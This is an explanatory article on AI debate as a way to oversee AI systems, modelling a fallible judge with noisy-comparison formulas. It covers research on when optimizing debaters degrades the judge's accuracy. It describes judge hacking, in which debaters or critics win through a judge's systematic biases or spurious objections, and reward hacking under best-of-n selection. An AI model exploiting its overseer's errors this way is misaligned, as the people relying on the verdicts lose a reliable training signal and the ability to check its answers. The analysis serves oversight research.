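# Noisy-convincingness models of a debate judge under optimization pressure

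## Training AI debaters against a judge who can be fooled

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than whoever checks their work. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, a judge picks the winner, and the debaters learn from the verdict. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model, and either can be persuaded by a false argument. A noisy-convincingness model is a simple mathematical description of such a judge. It gives each argument a convincingness score, and the argument with the higher score wins, subject to some random error. Researchers can use the model to try to predict, before paying for a training run, whether training debaters hard to win verdicts will move the judge closer to the truth or further from it.

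*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reproduces a debate that illustrates the difficulty of the judge's task. The debaters are answering a reading-test question about why the family in a short story is travelling together. One says that they are missionaries who want to colonize new planets, and quotes a character called Reba, who looks forward to a good-sized community and all the babies they want. The other says that the family sees a chance to make money, and quotes Grampa, who made a hundred million dollars and accuses his relatives of hanging around to gobble it up when he dies. The first debater then objects that Grampa is airing a personal grievance, and the second objects that Reba is only talking about having children.

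One of these answers is right, and the other is the wrong answer that annotators marked as the best distractor. The judge has not read the story and sees only the passages the debaters chose to quote. Based on those passages, a sensible person could choose either answer.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same test to compare judges' accuracy with and without a debate. Given only the question and the two answers, AI judges picked the true one 48% of the time and human judges 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Debate raised these figures to 76% and 88%. An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so most of the errors AI judges still made after a debate came from not being able to read it.

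Hiding the story from the judge is a convenient way to make the judge ignorant, but researchers worry about a judge who *reasons* less well than the debaters. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that a result about missing information may not carry over to that case.

### From a verdict to a reward

To train on verdicts, a developer has to turn them into numbers. Arnesen and colleagues set the reward for a speech to the judge's final confidence in the speaker's answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ask an AI judge for its verdict eight times and reward each debater with its share of the votes, so a debater with six votes gets 0.75 and its opponent gets 0.25. Nobody needs to know the right answer, which is why debate appeals to people who expect to supervise work they cannot check. It also means that a false argument gets the same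 reward as a true one if it convinces the judge equally well.

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to use such rewards. The model produces many arguments, the training algorithm makes the higher-reward ones more likely, and the cycle repeats thousands of times. Arnesen and colleagues used a closely related method that learns from pairs of speeches. At each of the model's turns, they sampled two speeches, continued the debate from each to its end, and trained the model towards the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. Against other versions of itself, the model's win rate rose from 31% to 67%.

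Both debaters in these experiments are copies of one model, a setup called self-play. Because they share one set of weights, they improve at the same rate and stay roughly equal in skill, although one can still gain an advantage from speaking last or having the easier role. This rough equality also matters for safety, because a much stronger debater may get away with lies that its opponent cannot refute.

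Best-of-n sampling applies pressure with less compute than training and leaves the model unchanged. The developer draws n candidate arguments and keeps the one that the judge, or a model standing in for the judge, scores highest. Khan and colleagues drew up to 16. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used the method as a preliminary test for reinforcement learning, reasoning that a protocol that fails under best-of-n has little chance under real training. Passing is weaker evidence, because best-of-n looks for the best argument on one question at a time, whereas reinforcement learning can learn a trick that works on the judge across all questions. "Optimization pressure" means how strongly a procedure selects arguments, or whole models, for winning, so the term covers both methods.

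Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer and no opponent replies. The assigned answer is true half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right on half the questions. A 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, presents consultancy as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that forcing a consultant to defend answers it would not endorse can make the baseline artificially weak. They instead use an open version, in which the consultant works out its own answer and then defends it.

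### Why anyone expects the truth to win

The idea of training on debates goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In its zero-sum game, two agents see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human decides who gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

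Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after the second statement might have forgotten about the passport and felt sure of Bali, and one who stopped after the third might have chosen Alaska without knowing about the expedited service. The hope is that a false answer always has some flaw of this kind, that a capable opponent will find it, and that the argument will narrow to a point simple enough for the judge to settle. If so, then at a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing its strategy alone, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that this is an empirical claim,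 which could hold in some settings and fail in others.

In the proposal, the debaters also choose their own answers, and may even choose the same one, so neither is forced to lie. Most later experiments drop this feature. It could let debate train a model to be honest without anyone defining honesty, because if true answers are easier to defend, a debater trained to win will choose them. But it will choose the false answer on any question where that is easier to defend. In the reading-test experiments, one debater always has to defend the false answer. Assigning sides this way is reasonable, since two debaters who agreed would leave nothing to judge, and Irving and colleagues recommended it for tests with human debaters, who might be inclined to be honest. But these experiments measure whether the judge can tell the two sides apart, so one has to infer whether debaters free to choose would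 pick the true side.

The 2018 paper included one small experiment on images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels that the debaters revealed in turn. With random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, and the liar had to declare a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With random pixels, the judge's errors were scattered across the digits, but the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, because it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Adversarial search had raised the overall score but also exposed this particular judge's weaknesses. The liar in this game could only select pixels, not fake them, which favors the honest debater more than open argument does, since debaters there can make things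 up.

Irving and colleagues titled one section "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but rejected the idea because, without a prior definition of honesty to enforce, the debaters could collude on lies that sound consistent. They rely instead on the opponent, who is rewarded for exposing falsehoods. A questioner raised the same worry after the 2024 talk and got much the same answer, with the added point that the judge can insist on rules of good faith. This defence is limited by the judge's ability to recognise when a falsehood has been exposed.

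### When winning and being right come apart

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it. In a debate, the measure is convincingness and the goal is truth. The two usually go together at first, but an argument can also convince through its length, its confident tone or a quotation taken out of context. A debater under pressure to win will use these methods wherever they are easier than being right. Winning through the judge's errors is called judge hacking. Arcadia Alignment look for a sign of this, a win rate that rises while accuracy falls. They found it on a set of programming problems when they selected the solutions that a weak judge rated highest, but the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on a set of visual puzzles. Optimization pressure alone therefore does not make a measure unreliable. Goodhart's law covers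 several distinct failures, and an opposing debater can probably fix only some of them.

Experiments have found that judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that pick the true answer, can rise, stay the same or fall as debaters or consultants get better at winning. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiments, training debaters raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants raised their win rate from 36% to about half but did not make the judge more accurate. Khan and colleagues saw accuracy rise as their debaters grew more persuasive and fall as their consultants did. Both groups used the same reading test, so their agreement on debate is weaker confirmation than two independent results would be.

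This question is often confused with the simpler one of whether debate beats having no debate. Accounts differ even on the simpler question. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reports that debate always led to more accuracy in Google DeepMind experiments from 2024. Elasky and colleagues describe the effects in those experiments as weak or null where the judge could see all the relevant information. A protocol can also beat its baseline today while its accuracy falls with every further round of training, so how accuracy changes with training matters more for a forecast than initial accuracy does.

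### Two kinds of accuracy

Researchers report two accuracies that are easy to confuse, the judge's and that of the trained debater's own answers. In the reading-test debates, the experimenter assigns the answers, so only the judge's accuracy can be measured. Both can be measured when a debater has to produce its own answer. In the mathematics experiments of Kenton and colleagues, for example, a model called Alice solves a problem, a critic called Bob attacks the solution, and the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct.

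Judge accuracy and Alice's ability to solve problems can move in opposite directions. Suppose there are 100 problems. Before training, Alice solves 60, and the judge accepts 50 of those and rejects 30 of the 40 wrong solutions, for a judge accuracy of 80%. After training, Alice solves 75, but Bob has become so good at casting doubt that the judge accepts only 40 of them, while rejecting 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Judge accuracy has dropped to 60% even though Alice has improved. Kenton and colleagues cite a concurrent experiment in which the solutions improved while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

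Judge accuracy can also be misleading when debaters choose their own answers. If Alice is right on 75 problems out of 100, a judge who accepts every answer without evaluating it is 75% accurate. Kenton and colleagues therefore report the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between verdicts and truth that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

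The debater's own accuracy ultimately matters more to a developer than the judge's, because in use the model would normally just answer, with no debate and no judge. Judge accuracy matters during training, since the verdicts are the model's only training signal. But the two are less closely linked than one might expect. Kenton and colleagues handicapped their judge and gave Alice a rebuttal to compensate. The handicapped judge started out less accurate than the standard judge had been in debates without a rebuttal, then got worse at a similar rate, and Alice's own accuracy was nearly the same. The researchers suggest that how fast a judge gets worse under pressure may matter more than how good it was at the start.

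## Writing the judge's verdict as a noisy comparison

To forecast how quickly a judge will get worse under pressure, we need to describe how the judge reaches a verdict. Psychology has a usable description in Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which considers a person who compares things two at a time, such as weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting. Thurstone observed that the same person, shown the same pair on different occasions, sometimes gives different answers. He concluded that the impression a handwriting sample makes fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person prefers whichever sample seems better at that moment.

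The same description fits a judge who compares arguments. Each argument has a typical convincingness, each reading adds some error, and the argument with the larger total wins. The argument with the higher typical convincingness wins almost every time when the gap is large, but only about half the time when the gap is small.

In a debate, the typical value has two parts. One comes from the answer itself, because some answers have better evidence behind them than others. The other is the debater's persuasion skill, which it brings to whichever side it argues. So for each side:

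convincingness = part due to the answer + debater's skill + error

The verdict depends only on the difference between the two sides' totals. The true side's total minus the false side's equals a lead plus the difference between the two errors. The lead is the truth advantage, d, plus the skill gap. Here d is the true answer's contribution to its side's total minus the false answer's, and the skill gap is the skill of the debater on the true side minus its opponent's. The true answer wins unless the errors favor the false side by more than the lead, so for a given lead, how often it wins depends on how the errors vary.

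### From errors to probabilities

Thurstone used the normal distribution, or bell curve. In his simplest version, every item's impression fluctuates by the same amount, and the fluctuations of the two items are unrelated. The difference between the two fluctuations is also normal, with a standard deviation √2, or about 1.41, times that of either one. If two arguments lie one single-item standard deviation apart, they are 1/1.41, or 0.71, standard deviations apart on the scale of the difference, so the better argument wins 76% of the time. Statisticians call this the probit model.

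The other common choice is the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that a Gumbel error falls below a value c is exp(−exp(−c)). Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, gives two reasons for using it: the difference between two Gumbel errors has a simple form, and the largest of several is also a Gumbel error.

The simple form takes only a few lines to derive. Let x be the true side's lead, and suppose that its error on this occasion is z. It wins if the false side's error is below z + x, which has probability exp(−e^(−z) · e^(−x)). To get the overall probability of winning, multiply this by the density of z, which is e^(−z) · exp(−e^(−z)), and integrate over all values of z. Substituting u = e^(−z) reduces the whole expression to the integral of exp(−u(1 + e^(−x))) from zero to infinity, which is

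σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the lead is zero. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* gives the general version, which requires the errors to be independent and have the same spread.

Solving the formula for the lead x gives x = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of winning. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds, so the lead is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. A debater who wins three times out of four has odds of 3 to 1 and a lead of ln 3, about 1.1.

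Ernst Zermelo used this formula in the 1920s to rate players from tournament results, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. In their version, each item has a positive strength, and an item of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a / (a + b). Setting each strength to e raised to the item's score gives the logistic function again. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce reached the formula from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. Heckman also derives the model from this axiom.

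The economist Daniel McFadden brought the model into the study of everyday decisions with *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974. He later credited the ideas behind it to Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak in Access Magazine. Economists call models of this kind random utility models because each option's value to the chooser has a part the researcher can predict and a part the researcher treats as random.

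Nothing about debate requires Gumbel errors. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that any cumulative distribution can turn a lead into a probability, and lists the logit and probit alongside an "arctan" model with much heavier tails. The choice hardly matters for close contests. At a lead of 1, the better argument wins 73% of the time under the logistic form, 71% under a probit with the same overall spread, and 75% under the arctan form. The differences are much larger at a lead of 6, where the worse argument wins about once in 400 times under the logistic form, once in 2,100 under the probit, and once in 19 under the arctan. The choice therefore has little effect on a forecast that a judge will be right 70% of the time, but a large effect on a forecast that a very good judge will almost never be fooled, and ordinary amounts of data provide little evidence about such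 rare events.

### The formula and its units

Judges can also favor a position in the debate, such as speaking last or appearing first on the page, or a role, such as critic. A third term, side bias, covers these effects. It is positive when they help the debater arguing for the true answer and negative when they hurt it. With logistic errors, the model is then:

P(true answer wins) = σ(d + skill gap + side bias)

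Suppose the truth advantage d is 1 and there is no side bias. If the debaters are equally skilled, the judge is right 73% of the time. If the debater on the false side is more skilled by 1, the skill gap of −1 cancels d, and the judge is right half the time. If that debater is more skilled by 2, the judge is right only 27% of the time. The truth advantage can also be negative. If d is −1, the judge is right 27% of the time when the debaters are equally skilled, and the debater on the true side must be more skilled by 1 to win half the time.

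The size of the judge's errors sets the unit for d. If a judge becomes half as noisy and nothing else changes, every lead doubles in log-odds, so a d of 1 becomes 2 and accuracy rises from 73% to 88%. A measured d therefore depends on the judge as well as the question.

Debate researchers often report skill in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. Khan and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to their debaters' win rates with the usual formula, in which a player rated R points above its opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−R/400)). This is a logistic function of R in which one unit of log-odds equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points.

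| Lead in log-odds | Probability of winning | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | −347 |
| −1 | 27% | −174 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 87 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 88% | 347 |
| 3 | 95% | 521 |

AI judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were 76% accurate, which corresponds to a lead of about 200 Elo points for the true side on this scale. Human judges were 88% accurate, which corresponds to about 346 points.

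Questions differ in difficulty, and such conversions ignore this. Suppose d is 3 on half the questions and −1 on the other half. The average d is 1, which would suggest an accuracy of 73%. But the judge is right on 95% of the first half and 27% of the second, or 61% overall, and working backwards from 61% would give a d of only 0.45. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so a large lead on easy questions does less to offset a deficit on hard ones than the average d suggests. The formula should therefore be applied to each question, or at least to each group of similar questions, before averaging.

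Side bias is easier to handle when the debaters can swap positions. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges favored one position, so they had each debate judged twice, once with the debaters' order swapped. If d is 1 and the favored position is worth 0.5, the true side wins 82% of the time from that position and 62% from the other. The average, 72%, is close to the 73% it would win with an unbiased judge.

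Swapping is not possible when a debater's role depends on who is right. Suppose Alice always defends her own solution to a mathematics problem and Bob always attacks it. The two are equally skilled, the truth advantage d is 1, and the judge leans towards critics by 1. When Alice is right, the bias cancels her truth advantage and the judge is right half the time. When she is wrong, the bias helps the true side and the judge is right 88% of the time. If Alice solves 75 problems out of 100, overall accuracy is about 60%, against 73% without the bias. The bias reduces accuracy more as Alice gets better at mathematics.

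The truth advantage closely resembles the "agent score difference" that *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes for comparing methods of supervision. This is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI has argued for that instead. In the paper's example, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the difference is about 0.29, a small incentive to tell the truth. The probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations.

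When two copies of one model debate and speak at the same time, the judge scores both copies on the same transcript, so its probabilities for the two answers must add up to 1. If the judge gives the true answer 0.8, the false one gets 0.2, and the score difference is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. This is the log-odds of the true answer, and it equals d provided that the judge's stated probabilities match how often it would choose each side.

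### Which errors a debater can exploit

So far, a single error term has covered everything that makes a judge unpredictable. This is enough to describe verdicts on a fixed set of arguments, but not to predict what happens when debaters start optimizing, because very different kinds of mistakes can produce the same 73% accuracy.

In the debate over whether the travelling family are missionaries or after money, a judge may choose the missionaries on Monday, then reread the transcript on Tuesday and choose the money. This variation is fresh noise, the fluctuation that Thurstone had in mind. An AI judge has it too if its verdicts involve random sampling.

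A judge may also misunderstand Grampa's complaint about his relatives the same way at every reading, taking it as a statement of why the family is travelling. This is an argument-level error. It persists as long as the judge and the argument stay the same, but it doesn't predict how the judge will treat other arguments on other stories.

A judge's preference for long arguments and a tendency to trust whichever side quotes more are systematic errors, because they affect every debate. Khan and colleagues capped every transcript at 900 words because they were worried about AI judges' preference for length. They also gave a lone consultant 300 words per speech and each debater 150, so that the judge read the same amount under both protocols.

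A small calculation shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a debater uses best-of-n sampling to pick from 16 arguments of equal merit, and the judge scores each one once. If the errors are Gumbel, the winning score exceeds a typical candidate's by ln 16, or about 2.8, on average, because of the property of the maximum that Bierlaire sets out. The debater then uses the winning argument against an opponent who wrote only one argument, also of equal merit.

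If the errors were all fresh noise, the judge would make a new, unrelated error when rereading the chosen argument, and the debater would win 50% of the time, just as it would without the selection. If the errors were all argument-level, the judge would repeat the same error in the chosen argument's favor, and the advantage of 2.8 would persist. The debater would then win 16 times out of 17, or 94%, without having a better argument, because each of the 17 equally good arguments is equally likely to be the judge's favorite and the debater holds 16 of them.

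Reinforcement learning responds to fresh noise in much the same way. A lucky verdict may push the model towards a poor argument, but the next verdict is as likely to push it back, so fresh noise slows training without biasing it. Systematic errors push the model consistently in one direction. If longer arguments win more often on every question, for example, the rewards favor length across the whole training set, and the model learns to write at length even on questions it has never seen. Argument-level errors fall between these two. A search on one question can easily exploit them, but a model can learn them in training only by memorizing particular arguments, or if many of the errors share a feature, which makes them systematic.

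The three kinds also respond differently to repeated judging. If a judge is right 73% of the time on a question and errs only because of fresh noise, taking the majority of nine independent readings raises its accuracy to 93%. If it instead misjudges the same 27 out of 100 arguments at every reading, its accuracy stays at 73%. An AI judge set always to give its most probable verdict has almost no fresh noise, so it looks perfectly consistent, but nearly all of its errors are of the kinds that debaters can exploit.

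Polling a panel of people carries a similar risk. Thurstone extended his law from one observer to a group in which each member judges every pair once. He thought this was safe as long as the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular elements. If half of a panel distrusts statistics, its divided verdicts may look like noise, but a debater can still learn to leave the statistics out.

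The two traditions behind the formula interpret its random term differently. For Thurstone, it represents fluctuations within one observer. In the economists' version, it represents whatever the researcher has not measured, and the person choosing may be entirely consistent. A debater that has seen thousands of verdicts may know more about the judge than the researcher does, and can exploit regularities that the researcher treated as noise. When it does, its measured persuasion skill goes up. The researcher could not have foreseen this from the original model, fitted before training, because a fit to one verdict per argument cannot distinguish lasting errors from those that change from one verdict to the next.

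Some systematic errors also change the truth advantage, d. If a judge prefers simple explanations and the truth about some topic is complicated, the preference helps the false side and lowers d on those questions. Both sides can exploit a preference for length, so that preference mostly adds to skill.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that each argument has its own score, regardless of the argument it is compared with. Thurstone knew this could fail. An observer in a generous mood may rate two handwriting samples a little higher, which doesn't affect the comparison. But an unusually fine sample can also make the other look worse, which exaggerates the difference between them. He thought this effect was slight for things as complex as handwriting. Debate creates this dependence by design, because a rebuttal is meant to lower the score of the argument it answers. For example,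 Bob's case for a holiday in Bali looked strong until Alice brought up the passport. An argument's score against a weak opponent may therefore be a poor guide to its score against one who knows what to attack.

A less obvious assumption is that all arguments are equally noisy. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, a paper that applies Thurstone's law, gives an example with three handwriting samples, where impressions of B fluctuate 1.5 times as much as those of A, and impressions of C 1.5 times as much as those of B. In the example, B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time. Someone who assumed equal noise would conclude that the steps from A to B and from B to C are the same size, but the second is 1.5 times as large. A judge whose impression of a technical proof varies more than its impression of a plain summary would lead to the same mistake, and a forecast that treated the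 two steps as equal would go wrong once the noise changed.

Luce's axiom causes a problem when a debate has more than two answers. Suppose a judge is evenly split between the missionaries and the money, and a third debater joins to argue that the family is hoping for an inheritance. This answer is almost the same as the money, so one would expect it to take most of its votes from the money and leave the missionaries with about half. But the logistic model keeps the odds between the first two answers even, so adding a third answer of equal strength leaves each with a third. McFadden calls this property "sometimes undesirable". Two-answer debates avoid the problem, which is one reason to prefer them for measurement.

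Even with two answers, the axiom requires the odds of one debater beating another to multiply. If debater A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each lead is about 1 in log-odds, so A leads C by 2 and must beat C 88% of the time. Real debaters need not follow this rule, and preferences between them can even be circular, with A favored over B, B over C, and C over A.

Suppose debaters can choose among three equally honest strategies. The Flooder makes as many separate points as the word limit allows, the Checker picks apart whatever its opponent has said, and the Storyteller offers a single vivid account of events. The Flooder beats the Checker 70% of the time, because the Checker runs out of words before answering everything. The Checker beats the Storyteller at the same rate, because a single account is easy to pick apart. The Storyteller also beats the Flooder at that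 rate, because the judge remembers the story but not the list of points.

No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce these results. The Flooder's score would have to be higher than the Checker's, the Checker's higher than the Storyteller's, and the Storyteller's higher than the Flooder's. If each pair debates equally often, every strategy wins half its debates, so the best fit gives all three the same score. The model then predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing and is wrong by 20 percentage points each time.

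A cycle like this would be especially misleading during self-play. Suppose the current model is a Checker. Training shifts it to flooding, which beats checking, then to storytelling, which beats flooding, and then back to checking, which beats storytelling. Each version beats the one before it 70% of the time, which is worth 147 Elo points. Adding up these gains gives an improvement of about 440 points, even though the model is back where it started. Testing each new version against several old ones would reveal the problem.

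It is unclear how common such cycles are in AI debate. Khan and colleagues' tournament had 20 debaters, which makes 190 possible pairs. Each debater played only four matches, so most pairs never met, and a cycle could easily have gone unnoticed. The matches were limited for practical reasons, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of debaters.

The formula also gives each debater a single skill number for both sides, so it can't represent a debater who is more persuasive on one side than the other. Khan and colleagues gave each debater two ratings, one for arguing for the correct answer and one for arguing for the incorrect answer. Their debaters were generally more persuasive on the correct side, and the difference between the two ratings was larger for the more persuasive debaters.

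The model can give each debater two ratings in log-odds, one for arguing the correct answer and one for arguing the incorrect answer. A debater's skill is the average of the two ratings, and its personal truth advantage is the correct rating minus the incorrect one. The true side's lead is still the skill gap plus d, as in the original formula, but d is now the average of the two debaters' personal truth advantages, so it depends on who is debating. Training raises d if it improves a model's true arguments more than its false ones, and lowers d if it mainly improves the false ones. A forecast that holds d fixed while skill grows leaves out one of the main things that training might change.

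Even two ratings may be too few, because a model can be good at arguing about stories and poor at arguing about mathematics. Khan and colleagues explicitly assume that their debaters perform equally well across all questions. They also found that different judges produced different ratings from the same debates. A rating therefore measures a debater's skill with one judge on one kind of question, and a developer who changes either has to measure it again.

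## Working out what happens when one advocate is optimized alone

A judge in consultancy has no second argument for comparison, so it needs its own standard for when an argument is good enough. The simplest standard is to accept the advocate's answer if the argument's convincingness is above a fixed threshold, and reject it otherwise.

### A lone advocate and a fixed bar

Suppose, as in standard consultancy, that half of the assigned answers are true. If we measure convincingness from the midpoint between the arguments for the two answers, the true answer contributes d/2 and the false one −d/2. The advocate's skill, s, adds to either, and the bar sits at zero. With logistic errors, the judge accepts a true answer with probability σ(s + d/2) and a false one with probability σ(s − d/2). The judge is right when it accepts a true answer or rejects a false one, so

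accuracy = ½[σ(d/2 + s) + 1 − σ(s − d/2)]

This formula is an extension of the model, not a published result. With d = 1 it gives:

| Advocate's skill (s) | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 62% |
| 1 | 82% | 62% | 60% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | 55% |
| 4 | 99% | 97% | 51% |

As skill rises from 0 to 4, the judge accepts 37 more of every 100 true answers, but also 59 more of every 100 false ones. At skill 4 it accepts almost every answer and is right only half the time.

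The exact figures depend on an assumption about noise. In a debate, the judge's errors about both arguments affect the verdict, but here there is only one argument. Using the same logistic curve therefore assumes that the bar varies about as much as the judge's impression of a second argument would. A steadier bar makes the judge more accurate against an unskilled advocate, but accuracy falls faster as the advocate is optimized. If the bar didn't vary at all, the errors would be smaller by a factor of about 1.41, and accuracy would start at 67%, then fall to 54% at s = 2 and 50% at s = 4.

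The judge is most accurate when it accepts half of the answers, so training an advocate that starts below that rate should not reduce accuracy at first. The formula may also explain why training consultants did not make the judge more accurate in the experiments of Arnesen and colleagues. Their consultant won 36% of the time at first, which with d = 1 corresponds to a skill of about −0.6 and a judge accuracy of 61%. Training it until it wins half the time would raise accuracy by only one percentage point, which would be hard to detect. The formula predicts a fall in accuracy only if training continues well past that point.

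The same calculation applies to the open version of consultancy, in which the model chooses its own answer. The model's incentive to choose the true answer is how much more often the judge accepts a true answer than a false one. This difference shrinks from 24 percentage points at s = 0 to 11 at s = 2 and 2 at s = 4, so a very persuasive model would earn nearly the same reward whichever answer it defended.

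### How far to raise the bar

A judge who knew the advocate's skill could raise the threshold for accepting an answer by the same amount, which would cancel the skill's effect. The judge would then accept true answers with probability σ(d/2) and false ones with probability σ(−d/2), and accuracy would return to 62% however persuasive the advocate became.

When an experimenter assigns the answers, the judge can estimate how high to set its bar for accepting them. It knows that half the answers are true, so if it accepts 87% of them, as it would at s = 2, it can raise the bar until it accepts half. This works if the advocate is equally persuasive on every question. Suppose instead that the advocate's skill is 4 on questions about stories and 0 on questions about mathematics, and that the judge hears equal numbers of each. With its bar at 2, the judge accepts 87% of the answers about stories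 and 13% of those about mathematics. It accepts half the answers overall, but its accuracy is only 55% on each subject. To do better, it would need a separate bar for each subject.

The problem is harder when the model chooses its own answers, because nobody knows what share of them is true. If the judge used to accept 60% and now accepts 80%, the model may have become better at finding the right answer or better at defending wrong ones. Raising the judge's threshold for acceptance is right in the second case but would penalize real improvement in the first.

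A developer can separate the two by testing the judge on questions with known answers. The arguments in the test have to come from the current model, since an earlier version's would show only how skilled the model used to be. The questions also have to resemble the ones that matter, which is hard to ensure if people cannot check the answers to those. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that training AI systems for human approval concentrates their remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, easy test questions would make the judge look more reliable than it is.

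Collecting more labels helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. They measured optimization by KL divergence, which describes how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from the original model's. They trained smaller models as judges on up to 300,000 comparisons between answers, supplied by a 70-billion-parameter model, and found that the useful amount of optimization grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling that amount would take roughly the square of the original number of comparisons, such as 100 million instead of 10,000. Their judges scored answers instead of setting a bar, but a judge learning where to set its bar probably faces a similar limit.

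The alternative is to limit the optimization pressure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective provably causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behavior is safe. Under the same conditions, constraining the AI's capabilities by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes. A fixed bar is a much more modest objective than those in the paper, but it also works best against an advocate of limited skill.

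### Picking the best of many answers

With best-of-n sampling, the judge only has to rank the candidates, so it no longer needs a bar. Suppose each candidate is an answer to the same question with a supporting argument, and each answer has an even chance of being true. Suppose also that the judge has read each candidate enough times to average out the fresh noise, so only argument-level errors remain.

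Whether a larger n helps depends on how quickly very large errors become rare, which is determined by the tail of the error distribution. The table shows how often the winning answer is true when d = 1 for three error distributions with the same standard deviation, about 1.28. The power-law example is a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. For large x, its chance of an error larger than x is roughly proportional to 1/x³.

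| Number of candidates | Normal errors | Gumbel errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 80% | 72% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | 73% | 51% |

A false answer needs an error larger by 1 to reach the same score as a true one. Under the normal distribution, the larger error becomes increasingly rare relative to the smaller one as scores rise. True answers outnumber false ones by about 3 to 1 among candidates that score 2, and by about 11 to 1 among those that score 4. Drawing more candidates raises the winning score, so the winner is increasingly likely to be true.

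Far out in a Gumbel tail, an error larger by 1 is about 2.7 times rarer, however high the score already is. True answers therefore outnumber false ones by about 2.7 to 1 among the top candidates, so about 73% of the top candidates are true, and drawing more candidates cannot improve this ratio. With a power law, very large errors are so common that the extra 1 hardly matters, since an error above 101 is only 3% rarer than an error above 100. An extremely high score then reflects a large error by the judge and gives almost no evidence about the answer, so the share of true answers returns to its initial 50%.

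Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the general result for errors that are independent of the truth. The limit depends on how much rarer a slightly larger error is, far out in the tail. If this difference in rarity keeps growing, selection approaches the best possible answer. If it settles at a constant, quality levels off, and if it vanishes, quality returns to the average of the unselected answers. The plateau depends on the size of the errors as well as on d. Halving the Gumbel errors in the example would raise it from 73% to 88%.

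With 16 candidates, the power-law judge does nearly as well as the normal one and better than the Gumbel one, so a small test would not reveal the problems that appear with more candidates. Gui and colleagues ran simulations with up to 512 candidates. Quality clearly fell within that range for their heaviest-tailed errors, but it was still rising at 512 for a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, although in theory it must eventually fall. They prove that no finite pool of candidates can guarantee that quality will keep rising beyond the size of the pool. A small test can also be too pessimistic. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger, and in one of them it falls at first and then rises.

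Even in the favorable case, accuracy improves slowly with more candidates. Under normal errors, going from 1,000 candidates to a million reduces the share of false winners from 7% to 2%. By contrast, a perfect selector fails only if every candidate is false, and the chance of this halves with each additional candidate. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that an imperfect selector can lose this exponential improvement even when more sampling always helps.

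### Why light tails are not enough

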